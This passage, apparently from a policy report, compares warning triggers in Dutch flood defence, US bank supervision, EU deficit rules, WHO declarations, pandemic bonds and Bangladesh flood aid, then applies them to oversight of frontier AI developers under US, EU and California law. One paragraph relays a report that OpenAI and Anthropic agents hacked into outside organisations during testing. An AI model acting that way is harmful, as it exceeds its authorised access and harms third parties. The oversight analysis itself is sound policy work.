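| 0.4 m | Drainage at IJmuiden, on the North Sea coast, begins to depend entirely on pumps |
| 0.6 m | Storm surge barriers close more often, which hinders shipping |
| 0.8 to 1 m | Drainage through the Afsluitdijk begins to depend entirely on pumps |
| 1 m | 60 per cent of the main flood defences, over 2,100 km, must be higher and wider than in 2050 |
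| 3 m | The present approach to flood defence is still technically workable |

Karremans concluded that the present approach, which relies on dikes and on barriers that close only when necessary, will last for a long time if there is enough space, sand, clay, money and capacity to do the work. Sea level rise does not require a decision to change this approach this century. The Maeslant and Eastern Scheldt barriers will need replacing between 2070 and 2100, but the reason is their age.

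The warning has had some effect on policy since 2019. The government has added protection of North Sea sand stocks to its draft national land-use plan. In December 2024 authorities agreed to update the strips of land they keep free for wider dikes. Most of the next steps will go into a national water programme for 2028 to 2033. Verdaas has asked for more. According to DutchNews, he calls in his review for new pumps at IJmuiden, costing around €2 billion, and for preparations to replace the Maeslant barrier to start now.

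When the warning came, the minister chose research, a response nobody had agreed on beforehand. The Dutch had agreed on a procedure in which experts would look for signals, advise the Commissioner every year and feed their findings into the programme. Haasnoot and colleagues explain that a signal meant an observed trend or a change in frequency. The programme had not fixed a value at which anyone had to act.

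It was probably a good choice. If the plan had required an immediate switch to, say, permanently closed sea dams, the Dutch would have spent a lot of money on a change that now looks unnecessary this century. But nine years passed between the first warning and the final report. If the research had shown that work on a new barrier should have begun in 2020, much of the lead time would already have gone. The government could have reduced this risk by agreeing in advance on a time limit for any study and on what would happen if it ended without a clear answer.

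### What the evaluations found

Ligtvoet and colleagues offered a design, based on work with two universities and meetings with the organisations involved. They could not test its results because the programme had only just begun carrying out its plans. Besides the Signal Group, they recommended a system for revising goals when the evidence called for it, and clear arrangements for using the findings in decisions. They also advised against having the same people coach the participants and judge their progress, since participants may not talk openly about what is going wrong if their coach will later judge them.

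Hermans and colleagues asked who should monitor what, and for whom. Besides the interviews about the IJsselmeer plan, they held two workshops, each with 10 to 12 government representatives. They concluded that two kinds of trigger need different people. Scientists and modellers can answer the technical question of how much climate change will make a measure ineffective, but they have no special authority on the political question of how much water shortage farmers should put up with.

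Even for the clearer triggers in that study, the interviewees gave only final values, with no expected path towards them, so a monitor would have trouble telling whether a trigger was ten years away or two. A nature organisation said that by the time you notice a decline in species, you are already too late. Participants also had in mind options not on the official map, including a return to the old, stable lake levels, so reaching a trigger might reopen the whole argument instead of starting the next measure.

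De Jong, de Vries and Timmermans (2021) make the most direct comparison of theory with practice in *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands*. They listed ten requirements of the method from the literature, five about organisation and five about tools. They then read policy documents and conducted 14 interviews with people from the Signal Group, the Commissioner's side, research institutes, water authorities and municipalities.

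De Jong and colleagues found the programme well organised, with clear roles and plenty of contact between the parties, but found its tools lacking. The national maps that were supposed to show alternative strategies showed only the preferred one, without signposts or points at which to switch strategy. Local officials hardly used scenarios and mostly planned for the average expected rise in sea level. The researchers conclude that the method, as practised, does not do enough to help the country adapt.

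Fourteen interviews are enough to show that the maps lacked switching points, which anyone can check, but not to show that the country is building its defences too late. The study compares Dutch practice with textbook theory, which may be wrong. In theory, planners should revise a strategy whenever important information arrives. The Dutch do so at fixed times, and de Jong and colleagues themselves expect this to work better in practice. Under a fixed schedule, the government reviews its plan without anyone first having to prove that there is an emergency.

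Evidence about the programme's results comes from an outside body, the Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Concerns about freshwater* (2026). The first phase of measures to secure fresh water cost €513 million, against a budget of €365 million. New rules for the level of the IJsselmeer took effect five years late. The minister had regarded the first-phase measures as easy to achieve, and many of them had been planned before they entered the programme. The second phase is also behind schedule. A better warning signal would not have prevented these delays, because everyone had already accepted the work.

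### How the programme does on the five tests

The Delta Programme does very well on access to data. The state's own institutes take most of the measurements, so nobody can hide a rise in sea level by refusing to cooperate. There are still gaps. The Court of Audit reported that a system for continuously measuring the flow of one branch of the Rhine was four years behind schedule. Local authorities also have no common rules for monitoring, according to de Jong and colleagues.

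The programme fails the test of ruling. The Signal Group can tell the Commissioner that a trend looks serious, and he can tell the minister, but neither can make a binding finding. Without agreed trigger values, they would have little to rule on anyway. The minister's letter of June 2026 may change this for some works, since a panel of hydrologists could certify a rise of 0.4 m at IJmuiden. To make that rise a trigger, the government would have to subtract the rise expected while the pumps are being built, and name somebody to declare that the sea had reached the lower figure.

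The government's duty to answer the Commissioner's advice is the strongest part of the arrangement. The advice comes up publicly every year, on the day parliament turns to the budget. The cabinet must show what it did with the advice, and the minister must put his conclusions from the debate in writing. The arrangement is weaker one step earlier, when the Signal Group advises the Commissioner. He said in 2021 that he would reply within months, but he does not appear to be under a legal deadline. If he played down a warning, it could still appear in the yearly programme, but it would reach parliament without his support.

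The programme does poorly at attaching responses to warnings. The sea-level warning led to a study because a minister thought it wise, and another minister might have set the warning aside. Some regions have alternatives planned, such as the deeper reserve in the IJsselmeer, but officials still have to agree that it is time to use them. The six-year review partly makes up for this by bringing the main strategies back for decision even if nobody has raised an alarm.

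The Delta Programme's funding and its Commissioner's tenure are less secure than its special law and fund might suggest. Parliament votes on the fund's budget each year, and the government has withheld inflation adjustments. The cabinet can have the Commissioner dismissed. While parliament was considering the Delta Act, Van Veldhoven (2011) proposed, in *Amendement van het lid Van Veldhoven*, a maximum term of seven years, which would not stop the cabinet from removing a Commissioner sooner.

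Despite this, the Commissioner has publicly told the government that its fund is too small and that the country must double its spending on water. This is good evidence that he is willing to embarrass the minister, but weaker evidence that he would report every kind of bad news, since a water commissioner benefits from persuading the government to spend more on water. He would have more to lose by announcing that a favourite project was unnecessary. The Court of Audit is better placed to do that because it does not run the programme.

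### What changes when the danger is AI

The Dutch system can tolerate long delays because the sea rises slowly. At 10 mm a year, it would rise 9 cm in the nine years from the first warning to the final report, which is serious but still leaves time to build. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every five months, it grows more than fivefold between one yearly report and the next. A regulator could copy the Dutch practice of requiring an answer by a fixed date, but the deadlines would have to be weeks or months apart, with an extra report whenever a developer finished training a more capable model.

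Fast change also makes it riskier to leave the response undecided. The Dutch could spend six years deciding what a warning meant because a wrong answer would do little harm in that time. An AI regulator may have to act before such a study could begin. This strengthens the case for agreeing in advance on at least a short, reversible hold, though it also makes good trigger values harder to choose, since nobody has a long record of past measurements to test them on.

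A tide gauge gives the same reading whoever pays for it, but the result of an AI test depends on the questions, the tools the model can use and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Often the tester is also the model's developer. An AI monitor therefore has a greater need than the Signal Group for a legal right to see the evidence, and it also needs somebody to rule on disputes.

The Dutch state also builds much of its own protection. When it accepts a warning about a dike, it can find the money, hire contractors and start work. When a government accepts a warning about an AI model, it usually has to persuade or compel a private company to withhold the model. But withholding a model takes much less preparation than building a storm barrier, and the developer bears most of the immediate cost instead of the taxpayer. The Delta Programme's main troubles, a shortage of public money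 and construction delays, would therefore matter less for this kind of response.

Dutch water policy involves conflicting interests. Farmers want fresh water, shipping companies want open waterways, and Karremans acknowledges that each set of measures would burden different regions and industries. These groups mostly argue about what to do and who should pay, and no company makes its money by denying that the sea is rising. A frontier AI developer, however, has a financial interest in the earlier question of whether the trigger has been reached.

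The Dutch monitors have managed without the power to make binding decisions partly because those who measure the water have little to gain from a particular reading. The flood-plain example showed that a government can struggle to keep a promise even when everyone sees the danger coming. With AI, a government would also be tempted to break its promises, and companies would have reasons to dispute the readings, so a similar body would need stronger powers to achieve the same result.

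## The record of triggers in banking, public budgets, epidemics and disaster relief

Since 1991, American bank supervisors have had stronger powers and a duty to use them when a bank's capital falls far enough. The European Union disciplines its members' budgets with a trigger that ministers vote on. The World Health Organization (WHO) declares emergencies, but no country has to act on them. Aid agencies have experimented with funding that is released by formula. All of these triggers have been activated at least once.

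### US banks: supervisors who have to act

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million, mostly to depositors, has $8 million of capital and can lose that much before anyone other than its owners loses money. If its losses exceed its capital, the Deposit Insurance Fund has to protect the insured depositors, so a supervisor who gives an ailing bank another year risks the fund's money.

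Hundreds of savings and loan associations, a kind of mortgage lender, collapsed in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how regulators had handled troubled banks. Its report *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. GAO asked for a "tripwire system", and in 1991 Congress created one, called prompt corrective action.

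Banks report their own finances every quarter, and examiners check them on visits. The main trigger is capital as a share of assets, with safe assets counting for less than risky ones. The table gives the 2011 levels for this ratio. Two other capital ratios also served as triggers.

| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
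| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The supervisor must take at least one stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or dismissing directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The supervisor must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify another course |

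The U.S. Code allows an exception to the 90-day rule but makes it burdensome to use. The supervisor must document why another course would work better, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the deposit insurance fund, must agree. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new determination. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets four conditions, including a positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. For many state-chartered banks, however, the FDIC is itself the supervisor, so no second agency has to agree.

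The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the scheme's first serious test. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories, and 270 of them failed. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reports that all 270 failures cost the fund money, although the scheme was meant to prevent or minimise such losses. Of the 299 banks that survived or closed without failing, only 30 were open and out of trouble by the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without falling into any of the three categories.

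The median loss to the fund was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 per cent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Supervisors had mostly done what the law required. A joint review by the inspectors general of the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately but that a system based on capital has inherent limits. Capital is a late signal because a bad loan reduces it only when the bank recognises the loss. By the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property came to 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that would later fail, against 1 per cent at healthy ones. Most of the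 failures came in 2009 and 2010.

The response was also slow compared with the speed at which banks failed. A bank generally has 45 days to submit its plan and the supervisor has 60 days to consider it, or 105 days in total. Nearly half of the banks that failed after going through the process did so within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised, so submitting and considering the plan could take up more than half of the time before they failed.

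Supervisors had often seen the trouble much earlier. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that more than four-fifths had been on a watch list, typically for about 21 months before they failed. Supervisors already had the power to act then, but in many cases they did nothing or acted only in the final days. This is a good argument for an earlier compulsory trigger, since the existing one came too late and supervisors did not reliably act without it.

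GAO recommended that regulators consider a trigger based on a measure other than capital, such as bad loans or risky concentrations of lending. Such a trigger would bring more false alarms. GAO built a statistical model from these kinds of measures and applied it to data from early 2008. The estimated chance of failing within a year was 20 per cent for banks that later failed without reaching the capital trigger, and 3 per cent for healthy banks. This is a useful warning, but if the estimate is right, four out of five banks with that score would survive the year. Closing them all would be absurd, though an extra inspection or a ban on dividends might be sensible.

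The failure figures may also understate the scheme's benefits. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the trigger, and the figures don't count banks that survive for this reason. Regulators also valued the 90-day rule because it helped state officials close banks despite strong pressure to give them more time, and because advance notice brought higher bids from buyers.

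### The EU's deficit rules: ministers who judge each other

Under the EU's budget rules, a government's deficit should not exceed 3 per cent of GDP, and its debt should be below 60 per cent or falling towards it. The European Commission monitors both figures and proposes each step. The Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides whether a deficit is excessive and whether the country has done enough about it. Under the original rules, a euro country that kept failing to comply had to pay a deposit, which became a fine if the deficit remained excessive for another two years. Dutzler and Hable (2005), in *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*, put the time allowed from the start of the procedure to sanctions at ten months.

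Germany had been the main promoter of these rules. In January 2003 the Council found that Germany had an excessive deficit, and in June it found that France did too. By November the Commission had concluded that neither had done enough. It asked the Council to agree and to give both countries formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

On 25 November 2003 neither proposal got the necessary majority. A country could not vote on giving notice to itself, but France and Germany could vote on each other. Dutzler and Hable attribute the result to mutual support between the accused and countries that expected to be accused later. The Council instead announced that it was suspending both procedures and gave the two countries until 2005 to comply. It asked France to cut its deficit by 0.8 per cent of GDP and Germany by 0.6 per cent, where the Commission had wanted 1 and 0.8 per cent. These differences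 are small, and Dutzler and Hable conclude that ministers were mainly avoiding the step that led to sanctions.

The Commission sued and won a victory of limited use, which the European Court of Justice summarises in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). The judges annulled the Council's announcement because ministers could not rewrite their earlier demands without a new proposal from the Commission. But the judges could not annul the failed vote, because a vote without a majority produces no decision. They accepted that the procedure may stall in this way. The Commission could in theory have sued the Council for failing to act, but Dutzler and Hable doubt that it would have won.

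By 2016 the EU's deficit rules looked tougher. On 12 July the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits, which legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. The Council's decision on Portugal put the standard fine at 0.2 per cent of GDP, or about €359 million, but allowed ministers to reduce or cancel it in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country.

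Both countries made a request. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) records that the Commission recommended cancelling the fines and the Council cancelled them. The official grounds were the difficult economy, both countries' reforms and their promises to comply. Commissioner Pierre Moscovici was franker in remarks reported by DW a month after Britain voted to leave the EU: "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public." That week, auf dem Brinke's *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine* (2016) pointed out that no country had ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

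EU governments complied with the EU's fiscal rules slightly more than half the time on average from 1998 to 2021, according to the European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker*. The tracker compares their figures with four rules, on the deficit, debt, spending and the structural balance (the budget balance adjusted for the state of the economy and one-off items). Sweden and Denmark complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Portugal and Greece complied a third of the time or less.

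The rules that were easiest to meet gave poor warning. In 2007, more than 80 per cent of EU members satisfied the deficit and debt rules, because a boom had raised their revenues. Far fewer satisfied the structural rule, which tries to exclude the boom's effects. Like bank capital, the headline deficit looked healthy until it was too late to act. From 2011 the EU also tolerated misses of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP on the spending and structural rules. Governments seem to have treated this margin as part of what the rules allowed, since the average miss then drifted to about 0.5 per cent.

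The rules may still have some effect without fines. Countries under an open procedure have tended to slow their spending and improve their structural balance, although lenders were often pressing them to do so too. Countries whose independent budget watchdogs date from before 2011 have a compliance rate about 20 percentage points higher than the others. The watchdogs may improve compliance, or careful countries may be more likely to set them up.

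France is again among the ten countries with open procedures. The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* reports that in November 2026 the Commission put eight of the procedures on hold, including France's, and asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action. Nineteen EU members are using a clause that temporarily loosens the spending limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary*.

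A finding against Bulgaria, which uses the euro, could lead to a fine of 0.02 per cent of GDP. Ministers are due to decide on 11 December, according to the broadcaster BNT's *ЕК препоръча на България да бъде наложена глоба за неизпълнение на процедурата*. Vesti.bg's *Европейската комисия затяга мерките срещу България заради дефицита* puts the fine at about €25 million every six months. As a share of GDP, each payment would be a tenth of the fine that Portugal escaped, so ministers may be more willing to impose it.

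### Emergency declarations by the WHO

Governments do most of the monitoring for epidemics. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's director-general decides whether it is one after consulting a committee of outside experts. The regulations define the trigger as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response, and they set no numerical threshold. After a declaration, the director-general issues non-binding recommendations to governments on matters such as screening and travel.

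Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014. The WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after the virus had killed more than 900 people in West Africa. The final toll was over 11,000. The next year, the Associated Press published internal emails and memos in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found the delay unjustifiable. It proposed an intermediate alert so that the WHO could warn the world without declaring a full emergency.

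The COVID-19 declaration came much faster. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency that day, with fewer than 100 confirmed cases outside China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, later concluded that he could have declared it on 22 January. The panel was more critical of the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen, and called it a lost month. The eight-day delay therefore mattered less than the fact that the declaration did not require governments to respond.

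Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing declaration. The new level may help convey how serious an outbreak is, but the Stocking panel had wanted a level below the existing declaration, so that a warning would come sooner. The recommendations are still only advice, and the United States has rejected the amendments.

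### Pandemic bonds: a formula that paid late

The Ebola epidemic also persuaded the World Bank that poor countries needed money they could get without appealing to donors. In 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds to investors. Japan and Germany paid most of the high interest that investors received. If an outbreak was large enough, investors would lose some or all of their capital, and the money would go to affected countries. The bonds and similar contracts known as swaps provided up to $425 million of cover, with a separate limit for each family of viruses.

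A private modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, applied a formula to published case and death figures, so nobody had to decide whether an outbreak was serious. For a coronavirus, the bonds could pay only once 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began, deaths had passed a minimum, at least 20 people had died in a second country, and cases were still growing fast enough. An outbreak that doubles every week would grow about 4,000-fold during the 12-week wait.

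By the end of March 2020 the world had already recorded about 750,000 cases. The figures for 31 March satisfied the formula, and AIR confirmed this in mid-April. The bonds and swaps paid $195.84 million, the most they could pay for a coronavirus, and the scheme divided the money among 64 of the world's poorest countries.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, had already argued in 2019 that the bonds' formula made payment too late and too unlikely. By then, the bonds had failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but too few of them died in another country to trigger a payment. A separate cash fund did contribute. In 2020, the World Bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

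The waiting period was meant to protect investors from paying for outbreaks that died out, and a looser formula would have meant higher interest or less cover. But money does the most to stop an epidemic in the first weeks, when nobody can be sure that an outbreak will become one. The formula delayed payment beyond those weeks to give investors that certainty.

### Flood money in Bangladesh

The UN tried paying earlier in Bangladesh. Its Central Emergency Response Fund set money aside, and aid agencies agreed in advance how they would spend it if forecasts showed a high probability of severe flooding on the Jamuna river. A long-range forecast would trigger preparations, and a shorter-range one would trigger the release of aid. Forecasters monitored the flood risk, and the agreed probabilities determined whether the fund would pay.

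The forecasts reached those levels in July 2020, and the fund released about $5.2 million. The World Food Programme used its share to send 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to each of some 23,000 households, mostly before the flood peaked.

Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst (2021) evaluated these payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. About three months later, they interviewed about 9,000 households by phone and compared those that received the money with similar ones that the programme failed to reach in time, largely for administrative reasons. Households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. They also lost fewer assets, did less expensive borrowing, and were eating better at the time of the interviews.

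The payments were not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Families with a working mobile-money account, for example, might have coped better with a flood even without the payment. The main comparison is also between early cash and no cash, so it is stronger evidence that cash helps than that early cash helps more than the same amount a month later. Still, paying on a forecast clearly can work, and a false alarm would have done little harm, since the money would have gone to poor families who could use it.

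### The UK Climate Change Committee

Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the Climate Change Committee advises the British government on limits for the country's emissions and reports to Parliament by 30 June each year on whether policy is on course to meet them. The committee has no money to release, but the government must reply to its report by 15 October, and ministers must publish their reasons if they set a limit that differs from its advice. On the five tests, the committee can get the information it needs, and the government must answer it. But it cannot make binding rulings, its findings do not automatically change policy, and it depends on ministers for its budget and members.

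Ministers reply to the committee and accepted its advice on the first six limits, but they have been less reliable about the policies needed to meet them. In 2024, after more than a decade of annual warnings, the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts required by 2030. Campaigners have had some success in the High Court, which ruled against the government's climate plans in 2022 and 2024 because the Act requires ministers to prepare policies that will enable them to meet the limits. A monitor without power may therefore still be useful to people who can go to court, if the law contains a duty they can enforce.

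The committee's position is less secure than its statute suggests. After its chair left in 2023, it had only an interim chair for about two years. In 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal the Act, which its MPs had overwhelmingly supported in 2008.

### When the triggers held

A trigger holds if the promised response follows when it is reached. As the pandemic bonds show, this is separate from whether the response does any good.

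| Arrangement | Response automatic? | Money set aside? | Measure hard to manipulate? | Did the response follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes, but often too late |
| EU deficit rules | No | No | Partly | Demands yes, fines no |
| WHO declaration | No | Very little | No | Late for Ebola, and largely ignored at first for COVID-19 |
| Pandemic bonds | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, late by design |
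| Bangladesh floods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly before the peak |
| UK Climate Change Committee | Only the reply | No | Mostly | Replies yes, policies partly |

Automatic responses held better than discretionary ones. The clearest evidence comes from the bank scheme, where the same supervisors dealt with the same banks under both kinds of rule. They usually acted when the law compelled them and often did not when they had a choice. The EU's experience is consistent with this. In 2003 the procedure broke down when it reached ministers who could refuse. In 2016 the Commission had to propose fines for Spain and Portugal, but the rules also let it recommend cancelling them, which it did, and ministers agreed.

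Setting money aside also seems to help, mostly by preventing an argument about who should pay. The money does not have to cover every emergency. The Deposit Insurance Fund had a negative balance of $21 billion at the end of 2009, yet regulators closed 157 banks in 2010.

The evidence on manipulation is more mixed. Nobody in Bangladesh could gain by altering a river forecast, whereas a bank has some freedom in valuing its loans and a government supplies the statistics by which the EU judges it. In 2009 a new Greek government announced a deficit of more than 12 per cent of GDP, far above what its predecessor had admitted. But France and Germany escaped penalties in 2003 without hiding anything. Everyone agreed that their deficits were over 3 per cent, but enforcement depended on a vote by EU finance ministers.

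The power of the party bound by a rule affects whether the rule is enforced, but weaker parties sometimes escape too. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. France and Germany had enough votes and allies to stop a procedure. Portugal also escaped, although it is not a powerful country. A weak party can benefit from a precedent set by a strong one, or from a judge who does not want to look cruel. In Bangladesh and under the bonds, donors and investors had already handed over their money when the trigger was reached, so nobody had to be forced to do anything unpleasant.

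Six cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and in these cases the features tend to occur together, since the automatic schemes are also the ones with money set aside. The cases are well known partly because something went wrong, while a trigger that successfully deters bad behavior attracts no inquiry. None of the cases involves a company that has to hold back its own most valuable product. They are more useful for showing how a promise can fail than for predicting how often promises will fail.

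A frontier AI developer resembles France in 2003 more than a flooded village, because it is powerful, produces much of the evidence about itself, and stands to lose a great deal from the response. The bank rules are probably the best model for such a party, provided the trigger gives earlier warning than capital does for banks. Their escape clause would be fairly easy to copy. A developer could release a model that had reached a trigger only if an outside body agreed in writing, and the permission would lapse after 90 days unless that body renewed it.

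## Reporting laws: what authorities can see of frontier training

American bank supervisors could act on their trigger because every bank had to send them its figures each quarter. A government that wants to hold AI developers to a trigger needs similarly regular information from them. Laws in the EU and some American states now require developers to report on their most capable models. They cover incidents and finished models fairly well, but give authorities much less information about training.

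### What a monitor needs to see, and when

Suppose a developer spends three months planning a training run, four months training the model, and two months using it internally before release. A monitor that first hears of the model on release day is nine months behind the developer. If the monitor needs two months for its own tests, it must hear by the end of training to finish them before release. To check whether thieves could steal the model, it must hear before training starts, because the model can be stolen as soon as training is under way.

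The monitor would want six kinds of information:

- **Planned training runs**, early enough to prepare tests and agree on security.
- **Computing power used**, during the run, because a developer may extend it.
- **Test results during training.** Developers save copies of a model as it learns, and tests on these copies can reveal a dangerous skill before the model is finished.
- **Use inside the company**, before staff give the model real work. A model can write software or attack other computers before any customer has seen it.
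- **Incidents**, within hours or days.
- **Safeguards**, before the model has the capability they are meant to contain.

### Computing power as a trigger for reporting

Because a model can't be tested before it exists, lawmakers need another way to decide which developers must report. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*), and later state laws have used the same figure.

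For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10^25, which is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the American one.

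A developer can do this sum before it starts training because, according to *Recital 112* of the AI Act's preamble, published by Mishcon de Reya, developers plan training carefully and allocate the computing power in advance. Advance notice matters because large data centres are fast. If 100,000 chips each do 400 trillion useful operations a second, they will pass 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in about 29. At that rate, a developer that reported two weeks after crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 would by then have used nearly six times that amount.

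Toh and Jain call compute a coarse measure whose link with a model's capability changes as algorithms become more efficient. If the compute needed for the same result halved each year, then after three years developers could match a model that now takes 10^26 operations with 1.25 × 10^25, and a 10^26 threshold would miss the new model.

A capable model can also stay below the threshold in other ways. A small model can gain some of a large model's skill by learning from its answers, which takes much less training compute. A developer can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. The simple formula also leaves out much of the compute used in later training, when a model practises on problems, because the model has to generate many attempts at each one. California's law counts this later training towards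 its threshold, so a developer there cannot rely on the formula alone.

The threshold can also catch a harmless model whose developer used a lot of compute inefficiently. This error is less serious because its immediate effect is some extra paperwork, and a response that imposes little burden can have a low trigger. The AI Act has a provision for each error. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

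### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on powerful models they were developing or planned to develop. According to the research group LawAI, companies had to give the Commerce Department information "on an ongoing basis" about training and its security, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. The department was collecting reports by late January 2024. That September it proposed a rule that would require developers to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months.

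The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. Critics argued that the law was about production, not restriction. LawAI's memorandum doubted this argument but conceded that the order used the law in an unusual way. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, whereas the reports required by the order had no end date.

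President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule. The order would have let the government see training earlier than the state laws that followed, but it lasted less than 15 months because a president can revoke a predecessor's orders.

### The European Union

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, confirms that the notice may be due before training is complete. But the notice only has to include information showing that the model has met the threshold. The AI Office may therefore learn how much computing power a developer is using but very little about what the model can do.

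Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent large developer that has not signed.

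The Code makes the deadlines more definite. Its signatories send the AI Office their safety framework. They must normally also submit a Model Report on each model's risks, tests and safeguards by the time it goes on the European market. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers that have not signed must explain how they will comply by other means, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025 must meet the rules by August 2027.

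These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the most serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but not these powers.

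*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code and weights (the parameters that make up the trained model), and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can appoint outside experts after checking their commercial ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing, so that the developer cannot study the test and prepare for it.

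In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. A short hold like this would suit an uncertain alarm, but the Commission cannot impose one because of danger alone, without a suspected breach.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside testing and how developers monitor models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the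 office.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their AI agents hacked into outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified the report.

The case may determine how much the EU can see before a model's release. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing, which is when the hacks happened. But Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies to risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. If the lawyers are right, the EU's monitor could have only weak powers during the months when developers first discover what a model can do, despite its strong powers over finished models.

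### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of breaching this duty. Large developers must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

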